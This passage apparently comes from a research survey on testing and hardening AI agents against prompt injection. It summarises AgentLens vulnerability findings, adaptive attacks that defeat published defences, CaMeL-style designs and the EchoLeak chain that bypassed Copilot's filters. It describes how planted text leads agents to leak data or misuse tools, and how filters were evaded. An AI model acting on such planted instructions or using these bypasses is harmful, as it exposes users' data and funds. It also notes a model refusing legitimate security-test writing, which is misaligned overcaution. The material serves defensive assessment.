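$$\text{Priority}(p) = 0.7\,\frac{V(p)}{V_{\max}} - 0.3\,\frac{\text{Len}(p)}{\text{Len}_{\max}}$$

$V(p)$ is the sum of the severity scores of all weaknesses on the path, and $\text{Len}(p)$ is the path's length. AgentLens divides each by its highest value among the remaining paths. Long paths lose points because each extra component is another place where the attack can fail.

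Suppose that an analyst gives the support assistant's ticket search a severity of 6, the account lookup 8, the email tool 6 and the refund tool 9. Counting the ticket form or chat window as a component, the three paths score as follows:

| Path | Total severity | Components | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ticket, search, lookup, email | 20 | 4 | 0.40 |
| B: ticket, search, refund | 15 | 3 | 0.30 |
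| C: chat, lookup | 8 | 2 | 0.13 |

Path C ranks last, although it takes a single request and needs no planted text. Adding up severities favours paths with many weaknesses, even when the attacker needs only one. This order would poorly serve an assessor with time for only one or two tests.

Lv and colleagues had enough time to test every remaining path, so the ranking had no effect on which vulnerabilities they found. Their results therefore support the graph but provide no evidence about the formula or its weights.

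For each path, an LLM receives the type of risk, the expected harm, the weaknesses and the guardrails, and writes a test input. It then builds a conversation of up to five turns around that input. This lets AgentLens test operations that an agent performs only partway through a longer task. The harmful content can arrive in the chat, a document, a code repository or a tool's result. The team set the success conditions in advance, and security experts reviewed the findings.

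### What AgentLens found

The five agents are popular open-source coding tools. AgentLens ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and took about 40 minutes per agent.

| Agent | Components with a suspected weakness | Paths | Validated vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

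The reduction from 535 suspicious components to 70 paths is probably the most useful result for assessors. Goose had more than half of the suspicious components but only 12 of the paths, so counting weaknesses would have been a poor guide to where testers should spend their time.

The number of validated vulnerabilities is 63% of the number of paths, a high proportion for leads from reading code. The remaining paths are harder to interpret because some may be harmless and others may have needed a better test or more than five turns.

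Lv and colleagues present AgentLens as a way to connect several weaknesses into one attack. This description fits Goose, whose attack paths had 3.83 weak components on average. But the average was 1 for MetaGPT and 1.06 for Cline, so almost all their paths contained a single weakness. For those two agents, the gain must have come from finding a route to the weakness and testing it.

The team also tried to measure what AgentLens misses. They collected 20 publicly known flaws in one version of OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms. With so few flaws, the 95% interval for the share found is wide, from about 53% to 89%. The model might also have read about these flaws during training, so the team ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times without AgentLens, and it found none, two and two. This is good evidence that AgentLens's procedure adds a lot, but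 a model that cannot list known flaws unaided might still recognise one when using a graph that leads to the right function.

To see which parts of AgentLens mattered, Lv and colleagues removed the weakness notes, the guardrail notes, the paths and the multi-turn conversations one at a time. Every reduced version found fewer vulnerabilities on Aider than the full tool. The version without paths is the most relevant to a combined programme, because the LLM still had the code and the list of weaknesses but had to work out the attack path itself. The team saw similar trends on the other four agents but reported detailed results only for Aider.

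The researchers repeated the last part of the procedure five times on Aider with the same graph. One run found eight vulnerabilities and the other four found seven each. AgentLens also found seven with a different model, GLM-5.2. The tests are fairly repeatable when the graph stays the same. However, Claude Code supplies many of the weakness notes, so a new graph could differ from the first, and these runs do not measure that variation.

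### Comparison with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit

Lv and colleagues ran two earlier tools, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, on Aider and on Langflow, which is used to build agents. AgentFuzz tests with single prompts, and Agent Audit, the static scanner described earlier, does not run the agent. They checked the findings of all three tools by hand.

| Target | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
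| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

According to the abstract, AgentLens detects 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as AgentFuzz. This ratio comes from Langflow alone, where AgentLens found 11 and AgentFuzz found 3. On Aider, AgentFuzz found none, so the ratio is undefined. The ratio is too unstable to be a headline result, since one more finding by AgentFuzz would have reduced it to 2.75.

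The Aider runs further explain why the tools differ. AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls leading to 44 sensitive operations. After the team removed chains that fell outside Aider's normal work or gave an attacker no meaningful way in, AgentFuzz generated 30 prompts, none of which reached a sensitive operation. It had no way to get the agent through the earlier steps of a longer task. By contrast, Agent Audit's reports on Langflow included dummy passwords in test files that did no harm when the application ran.

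The comparison gives totals but does not show how far the findings overlap. The three vulnerabilities Agent Audit found in Aider may be among the eight AgentLens found, or AgentLens may have missed them. If it missed them, an assessor choosing between the tools would have reason to run both.

AgentFuzz did no better when Wang and colleagues ran it on four Python agents in which TrustProbe had found 20 vulnerabilities. It made about 2,425 attempts over 57 hours and produced no verified findings. But TrustProbe delivers its attacks through installed skills, while AgentFuzz uses prompts. When Wang and colleagues pasted the text of the skills into a prompt, only seven of the 20 attacks still worked, so AgentFuzz may have been unable to find most of the vulnerabilities. The comparison also gives TrustProbe a perfect score automatically, because both tools are scored against TrustProbe's own findings.

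Across all 11 agents, 33 of the 104 attacks worked as prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the way a skill enters the agent affects what the agent does with it. They are probably right, since several agents include explicit instructions for the model to follow an installed skill. The size of the effect is less certain, because all 104 attacks had succeeded at least once as skills and the team did not rerun them in that form for this comparison. Some would probably have failed the second time by chance.

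### The Aider case and the trust boundary

Lv and colleagues give the most detail on a server-side request forgery in Aider. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a computer to send a request to an address they cannot reach directly. The target here is a cloud metadata address, where a machine in a cloud data centre can look up details about itself, sometimes including login credentials.

The attacker controls a code repository's README file, which presents the metadata address as a source of documentation. In the first turn, the user asks Aider to read the file. In the second, the user asks for a function that fetches the documentation, and tells Aider to test the connection by fetching the address. Aider asks for confirmation, the user agrees, and Aider's web scraper sends the request without checking whether the address is internal. In the last two turns, the user has Aider write and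 run a test with the same address.

It is unclear what the attacker has achieved. The request for the address is in the task instruction itself, and the user approves it. If Aider runs on the user's own machine, the user could have sent the same request from the command line. The README makes the request look reasonable, but this test does not require it to change what Aider does.

Lv and colleagues answer that the confirmation covers whether to fetch a page but does not check where the page is. They see the boundary as the restriction on network destinations, which Aider lacks. They assume an attacker who may use the agent directly or plant content for it to read, and they include shared installations where one user can harm another. The flaw has a CVE ID.

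That answer works for a shared server, where a user with access to Aider but not to the machine it runs on could use the scraper to reach internal services, which would clearly cross a boundary. On a personal laptop, the attacker would have to write the README and rely on the user to repeat the address and approve the request. The attacker would also need a way to receive the reply, and the test shows only that Aider sent the requests. The missing check is worth adding in either setting, but the test is stronger evidence of a weakness in the code than of an attack by an outsider.

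A better test would leave the address out of the user's instruction and let the README supply it. Someone who had not seen the test plan would then decide whether to confirm. If Aider still sent the request, the README's author would have influenced an action the user had not asked for.

The other published AgentLens cases vary in the same way. In eight of the 12 with CVE IDs, the harmful input comes from an attacker's file, code comment, patch or MCP server, so the attacker and the boundary they cross are easy to identify. In two others, it comes from the user. In one of these, MetaGPT reads files outside its workspace, which matters only if that user should not have had access to them. The last of the 12, a login code that Roo-Code sends without encryption, involves no injected text.

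The other teams differ on what counts as a vulnerability, which is another reason not to compare their totals. ChainFuzzer assumes a malicious user for 225 of its 365 vulnerabilities. That makes sense for the case Wu and colleagues have in mind, in which someone misuses an agent hosted on another company's computers. But many of the same applications can also run on a user's own machine, where the same actions by that user would not be an attack. The remaining 140 vulnerabilities involve outside content such as web pages and stored files, and would be the safer number to quote for an agent that people run themselves.

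Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to do something dangerous, so running a command is not a vulnerability if the server offers a tool for running commands. This rule seems right when the caller is entitled to run commands, but it needs to be applied carefully to agents that read outside content. The support assistant's refund tool is supposed to pay refunds, but path B is still an attack because an outsider's ticket triggers the payment.

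Wang and colleagues give the most explicit rule for when text from a skill may reach an operation that uses the agent's authority. This is allowed if the agent has validated the text for that operation, if the user has consented to that kind of use, or if the part of the system that enforces the rules can still determine where the text came from. A flow that meets none of these conditions is a trust failure. Under this rule, the Aider case would probably not be a trust failure, because the user confirmed the request.

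Consent also depends on the agent's approval settings. In TrustProbe's main runs, agents with an approval system used their most permissive mode. TrustProbe then repeated the 89 attacks that applied to agents with adjustable approvals, using the strictest settings that would still run unattended. Thirty-one still worked, either because the agent took a route that bypassed the approval rules or because the rules did not cover the operation. These 31 are the strongest evidence in the study because their success cannot be explained by the operator having switched the protection off.

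### Fewer false alarms, unknown misses

Using attack paths to direct tests gets agents to places that less guided tests fail to reach. Running the attack also removes many of the false alarms that static analysis produces. On the four Python agents, an older static analyser called LLMSmith identified five of the 20 vulnerabilities that TrustProbe found, and produced 328 reports that Wang and colleagues classed as false. They inspected only some of those reports by hand, so the exact number is uncertain, but a developer would have had to read many reports to find the five vulnerabilities.

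VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of the flaws it detects. Two other MCP scanners wrongly flagged 25% and 43% of the same servers. By the rule of three for zero events, VIPER-MCP's true false-alarm rate on similar servers could still be as high as about 2%.

The rate of missed flaws is much harder to establish. VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%, but 67 of those servers were in the set because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, which is 16%. The true rate may be higher still, because the flaws in those 63 had already been published, and the team kept only servers that they could run and whose languages the tool supports.

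An assessment can also miss flaws because of the model that writes its tests. Sun and colleagues tried five models in that role on the 130 vulnerable servers. VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw on up to 88 servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but on at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to write the tests. An assessor who saw only that last count would have thought almost all the servers were safe.

Tools that trace an attacker's text to a dangerous function are not designed to find some other flaws, such as ways to make an agent exhaust its computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a directed fuzzer that found 36 of these resource-exhaustion vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 popular agents. ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP would also be unlikely to report path C, because its flaw is a missing check. AgentLens is more likely to report it, since OWASP's list includes the abuse of privileges.

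All five tools also need the agent's source code or a detailed view of the running system, and the teams tested them mostly on open-source software. The support assistant's supplier could use them before a release, but the shop could not if it rents the assistant as a hosted service.

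## What repeat tests show about hardening

Once the testers have shown that path A works, the shop's developers change the assistant and the testers attack it again. If the new attacks fail, the change may have removed the path, or the testers may have tried the wrong attacks. How much a failed attack proves depends largely on what the developers changed.

### Resistance and containment

Hardening by resistance makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, through training, warnings in the system prompt or filters that remove suspicious text. Hardening by containment limits the damage if the model does follow them. It includes narrower permissions, isolation, control over where data may flow, restrictions on outgoing connections and human approval. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt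 Injection in LLM Agents*, calling resistance in-band and containment out-of-band. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on containment, so they have a commercial interest in favoring it.

The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. In the full test of path A, 6% of attempts succeeded, which gives a 71% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Suppose a better system prompt halves how often the model follows the ticket. The rate per attempt falls to 3%, but the chance over 20 attempts is still

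$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{20} \approx 0.46.$$

To reduce that chance to 1%, the developers would have to cut the rate per attempt about 120-fold. A rule in the email tool that rejects unknown addresses reduces the chance of success at the last step of path A to zero, so further attempts don't help the attacker unless the rule has a bug or the data has another way out.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some scenarios therefore seem to have been much harder to break than others, though most were broken within a hundred attempts.

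### Which change cuts which path

Paths A and B both require the search to return the outsider's ticket and the model to follow its instructions, so a change that prevents either step blocks both paths.

| Change | Path A | Path B | Path C | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email only to the account holder's registered address | Cut as drawn | Open | Open | Sending a receipt to anyone else |
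| Check authorisation in the lookup code | Open, for the logged-in customer's record | Open | Cut | None that a customer should have |
| Require approval for email and refunds after the model reads untrusted text | Interrupted | Interrupted | Open | Immediate emails and refunds |
| Search only the customer's own tickets and staff articles | Cut | Cut | Open | Answers taken from other customers' tickets |
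| Improve training, prompts or filters | Less likely | Less likely | Perhaps less likely | Whatever the model or filter wrongly refuses |

Limiting the search is the best single change for this assistant because it cuts two paths without relying on the model or a person. Together with the authorisation check, it cuts all three paths as drawn.

This depends on knowing which customer each ticket belongs to. Anyone can use the shop's form, so if the application files tickets under whatever email address the sender types, an outsider can add a ticket to a customer's history. The application therefore has to establish ownership through a login or a confirmed email address. Staff could also copy planted text into an article. The email rule is worth adding for these cases because it would still block path A if planted text came from a new source.

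Approval covers A and B and leaves every tool in place, but it would hold up nearly every email and refund because this assistant reads tickets in nearly every session. At 300 requests a day and a minute each, approval would take five hours of staff time a day, and someone who has just approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one closely. Narisetty and colleagues warn about this approval fatigue and add that attackers can target the approver's judgement as well as the model.

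Approvers will also struggle when an attack resembles the work they expect to see. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system of limits on what agents may do. Of the attacks that still got through, 14 (78%) used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task. At the shop, a customer might ask for a refund they are owed while a planted ticket changes the amount or the payee, so the approver still sees a refund, as expected. The approval screen should therefore show the payee, amount and order as recorded in the shop's database, not a summary written by the model.

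### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against relying on resistance. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The defences used prompts, training against known attacks, filters, or a hidden test that the attacker was assumed not to know about.

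Each attack ran in a loop in which the attacker proposed some text, scored the result and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. Depending on the defence, the team ran the loop with gradients from the model, reinforcement learning, an LLM that rewrote earlier attempts, or human contestants. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences.

The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, using 80 scenarios and up to 800 queries for each. These are the results for seven of them on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

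| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the input) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
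| MELON (hidden second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard would have passed a repeat test that used only the fixed attack. The GPT-5 Mini results show the weakness of such a test even more clearly, because the fixed attack never worked on that model, with or without a defence. A developer who added a useless filter and replayed the attack would have recorded a perfect result, yet the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model.

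Some defences made attacks harder. PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 49%, although the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as one layer that blocks unsophisticated attacks, which seems reasonable given these numbers.

More than 500 people took part in the human contest. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people's combined results with a single run of a program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

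The contest also shows that a success rate per attempt can mislead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may not have made the model weaker, since contestants competing for a prize could resubmit shorter versions of texts that had already succeeded. Before comparing two versions in a repeat test, testers have to fix the number of attempts and how they choose them.

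The attackers in this study saw the agent's output, and sometimes a filter's confidence score, after every attempt, whereas the shop's outsider, who uses the ticket form, sees almost nothing. But an outsider who can buy the same model and filter could practise on a copy. Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to learn whether each defence could be broken, not to measure how hard that would be.

### What the 2026 tests add

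A year later, fixed attacks and many older adaptive ones had stopped working on the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tried a stronger attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report. For each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents in eight teams shared notes and made up to 320 attempts to get a model to call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of the calls were harmless because the researchers wanted to measure whether the model obeyed planted text, separately from whether it could recognise a crime.

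When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another instance of itself, the target resisted in 66 scenarios, compared with ten for Gemini 3.8 Flash and one each for three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The team switched off Google's defences outside the model for these tests, so the figures do not describe the finished products. Resistance might also depend on the action the attacker wants, as a model could refuse to email account records but still log a false blood pressure reading.

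The results depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. Over 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but in 87% when Argon itself was. That fell to the 66% above when Argon could use all 320 attempts. The attacker also did better when it could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon failed to break 35% of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies and could not save new ones, but only 5% when it could. A supplier could therefore get a clean or a worrying result for the same assistant by choosing a different attacker.

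Other teams have found the same weakness with other methods. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than non-adaptive ones against every type of defence it compared. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use such a check in its chat window, but it would not stop path A unless it also covered outgoing emails. A customer's record may also be harder to recognise than a fixed secret.

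Containment has had less adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, on AgentDojo tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Because an LLM writes and updates Progent's rules, the team also wrote an adaptive attack to make that LLM permit a harmful call, which succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

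An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording aimed at the rule-writing model was less persuasive to the agent, and they don't claim to have shown that Progent is robust. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attacks succeeded even without a defence, so it can't be used to measure Progent's effect on attacks. Progent's drawbacks are clearer, as the share of user tasks completed during attacks fell from 45% to 27% and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

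### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, chooses the agent's actions before any untrusted text can influence the choice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a customer asks the support assistant to email them a summary of past tickets about a broken zip.

1. A privileged model reads the customer's request but no tickets. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: search the tickets, summarise the advice, email the summary to the customer.
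2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a ticket's text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores that model's answer as a value in the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
5. When the program calls a tool, a policy written in code inspects the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

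The outsider's ticket can't add a record lookup or a refund, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the ticket. This stops path B, and path A as drawn. The ticket can still corrupt a value. If the program took the recipient's address from a ticket, the outsider could supply their own address, and the policy would have to reject it because of its source. Path C would remain open, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and the fault is in the lookup tool.

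Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attacks would fail in most scenarios where the plan doesn't depend on untrusted text. They also note that this kind of design suits only a limited set of tasks.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No attack succeeded under the conditions CaMeL claims to cover.

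*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which triggered the benchmark's text-matching check but caused no real harm. In the other, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment. CaMeL's developers put this case outside their threat model because the user had let the document's contents determine the action. A shop employee who tells an assistant to "do what the ticket asks" would create the same problem.

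Two later reruns found a greater loss of completed tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 legitimate AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In at least 22 of the failures, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In at least 17 others, CaMeL's policies blocked the task, and a stronger model would help only if it could find a plan that the policies allowed.

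*The LLMbda Calculus* reports a rerun in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, some attacks got through. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Separating the privileged model from untrusted text achieves little if the program it writes lets that text choose the action.

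CaMeL also has side channels, through which an attacker can learn something about the data from how the program behaves, without receiving it directly. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two, one of which works by triggering an error. CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent harm done by text alone, so a planted ticket could still put a false refund period into the summary.

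Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states, to look for violations. The shop could require approval before any refund:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \text{approved})$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means that the statement must hold at every point on every possible run. If the checker finds a run that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of that run and requests a new program. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express rules about the order of events.

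CaMeLoT completed 51 of the same 97 tasks, about as many as CaMeL. In another test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, the team had designed those plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express. Of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo tools, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 in advance. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file.

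Other researchers have extended CaMeL to new kinds of agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to groups of agents and measures both attacks and ordinary tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer. That version omits the data policies, so an attacker can still mislead the quarantined model into supplying a harmful value, although extra checks inside that part of the system make this harder. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security without the loss of completed tasks that is CaMeL's main drawback. If independent teams can reproduce that result, the loss may not be inherent in the approach.

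### Controlling data flows between MCP tools

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL could put checks between the agent and its tools. A sandbox that restricts outgoing connections helps, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, planted text can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message. The checks therefore have to cover the content and destination of each call.

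*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that every MCP tool call passes through. Someone labels the data each tool reads, and the places it writes to, as high or low confidentiality. The gateway tracks the confidentiality level of the whole session and blocks calls that break the policy. Optional labels can restrict a tool's access to files, programs and network addresses.

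Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs used as its example. When the agent reads a public issue, the gateway marks the session as low. If the agent then follows the planted instruction to read a private repository, which is labeled high, the gateway blocks the request. The case study explains how the policy would stop a known attack, but the thesis reports no attack success rates or measurements of ordinary tasks. The thesis also assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

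In the support assistant, what gets blocked depends on how the shop labels ticket search. If the shop labels it low because anyone can submit a ticket, the same policy would block account lookups after every search. That would cut Path A, but a customer who asked about the returns policy could not then ask about an order. If the shop labels it high because tickets contain private messages, the lookup could go ahead, but a policy against sending confidential data to low destinations would block the email, so the customer would no longer get answers by email.

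Confidentiality labels alone would miss paths B and C, as in toxic flow analysis. Ntousakis recognises a related problem, where a single tool handles both public and private data, and suggests either having the tool report the data's confidentiality level at run time or splitting the tool in two. The shop could split its email tool into one version that writes only to the registered address and another, labelled low, for everything else.

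### Warnings in tool descriptions

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) describes SpellSmith, a system that is meant to protect faulty MCP servers without changing their code. SpellSmith adds warnings to the description that the model reads before it uses a tool. The warnings name the dangerous operation, the inputs an attacker might control and the kinds of request to refuse. SpellSmith then prompts the model to reconsider each planned call. SpellSmith counts as resistance because the faulty code stays in place and the model has to avoid triggering it.

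The team tested it with GPT-4o and 792 fixed attack prompts based on real vulnerabilities. These are the shares of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

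The last figure is one prompt out of 792, compared with four for the warning about the wrong vulnerability. Because the wrong warning worked almost as well, much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general. Shi and colleagues report no results for legitimate tasks, and a model that refused every call would have scored zero. They also report no results for an attacker who rewrites prompts in response to the warnings. The attacks came through the user's own input, so the study doesn't show whether the warnings would help against a planted ticket.

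SpellSmith could be useful while a server's owner prepares a proper fix, which took 37 days on average in the cases the team studied.

### How to repeat the test on path A

Suppose the shop's developers add a filter that recognises the ticket from the first test. The testers replay that ticket in 100 sessions, then try ten new tickets with the same goal in ten sessions each. They also test a version with no filter that limits email to the registered address. With invented numbers, these are the emails that reach the outsider per 100 sessions:

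| Version | Original ticket | New tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 6 | 5 |
| With the filter | 0 | 5 |
| With the email limit | 0 | 0 |

If the testers had replayed only the original ticket, the two changes would have looked equally effective. The filter blocked one text and left every condition of path A in place. Even with the email limit in place, the testers should report how often the model requested the forbidden email.

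The testers need the top row to show that the new tickets can work at all, just as Gasmi and colleagues included configurations they knew to be vulnerable.

After trying the new tickets, the testers should let an attacker adapt. They should decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, which model or people will write the attacks, and what the attacker can see. It is safest to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since suppliers sell the same product to many customers. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest using the strongest attacker model available and letting it learn from earlier attempts.

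An automated attacker also needs some sign of progress. In *RAISED* (2026), an adaptive attacker scored zero on every attempt against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving 0.4 points out of 1 for calling the right tool and the other 0.6 for the right arguments, but they count an attack as successful only if it scores above 0.99. The shop's testers could likewise give the attacker partial credit for a record lookup, but count the attack as successful only if an email arrives in the test mailbox.

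That success criterion should stay the same before and after hardening. If the first test counted delivered emails and the second counts tickets that get past the filter, nobody can tell whether the assistant has improved.

The testers should also run the same set of legitimate tasks on both versions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the Protect AI filter reduced completed AgentDojo tasks from 72 to 38 out of 97, a loss that an attack-only test would not have shown. The shop's set should include legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to send a receipt to a work address or a ticket that contains step-by-step instructions. Time to completion also matters if the developers have added an approval step.

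Testers can check a containment rule with less effort by bypassing the model and sending requests straight to the email tool, using unknown addresses, several recipients, or a registered address that changed a minute earlier. Fixes in code need this kind of testing too. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repaired MCP vulnerabilities and found four still exploitable.

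## What incidents and field reports show

Most of the tests described so far ran on copies, benchmarks or agents that the testers had set up themselves. Disclosed vulnerabilities and field reports concern products that people were already using, so the permissions, data and mistakes are real. An assessor can lay out a disclosed case as an attack path, like path A, and ask whether an analyst could have found it beforehand. The assessor can also compare the case with a model-only test, in which the tester gives planted text to the model alone and reads its reply.

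### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a retrieval-augmented assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats to answer questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Security could make Copilot leak data to an outsider. The source was an email, which anyone could send, and the sink was an image in Copilot's answer. The image's address contained the data, which leaked when the employee's browser automatically loaded the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

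This is close to path A, with an image in place of the email tool. Microsoft had controls along the route, and the team got past four of them:

| Step | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Classifier for prompt injection | The text read like instructions to a human recipient |
| Copilot's search returns the email | None described | One long email covered many office subjects |
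| The model puts private data into an image address | Filter that removes outside links | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
| The browser loads the image | List of allowed sites | An allowed Microsoft Teams address would fetch pages from other sites |
| The employee reads the answer | Citation of sources | The email told the model not to mention it |

The leak required the classifier, the link filter and the list of allowed sites all to fail, while the missing citation only helped to hide it. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also treats the attack as a chain of bypasses. Ravia's team showed that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects. His report establishes that an attacker could complete the path, but it gives no success rate.

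An analyst could have outlined the path, since Willison (2025) wrote that the same kind of leak had already turned up in a dozen products. Predicting that the controls would fail was harder. A graph that records each control only as present or absent, as ATAG does, would have left out the path because of the link filter. Ravia's team had to search the allowed sites by hand, and the first usable one they found, on SharePoint, required the employee to accept an invitation. An analyst should have kept the path on the list and asked testers to attack each control.

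Testing the model alone might have shown that it would put private data into a URL, but not whether the filter would remove the URL or the browser would load it. The same test result would have been a false alarm for an assistant whose filters worked.

Harm to customers was possible but not established. The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) marks the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation. CISA made that assessment three days after the record appeared, and Ravia relies on Microsoft, so these statements may all go back to Microsoft's investigation. The advisory doesn't explain how Microsoft checked for exploitation.

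The same record gives the flaw two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes two effects that the database's score leaves out, harm beyond the faulty component and an attacker's ability to alter some data.

Aim's researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The advisory does not identify which step of the attack the patch blocked. Ravia recommends a guardrail developed by his company, which is meant to catch external text written to exploit internal data, but he gives no test results for it. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot.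 It does not describe the attack path, so the two flaws may be unrelated.

### The GitHub MCP exploit

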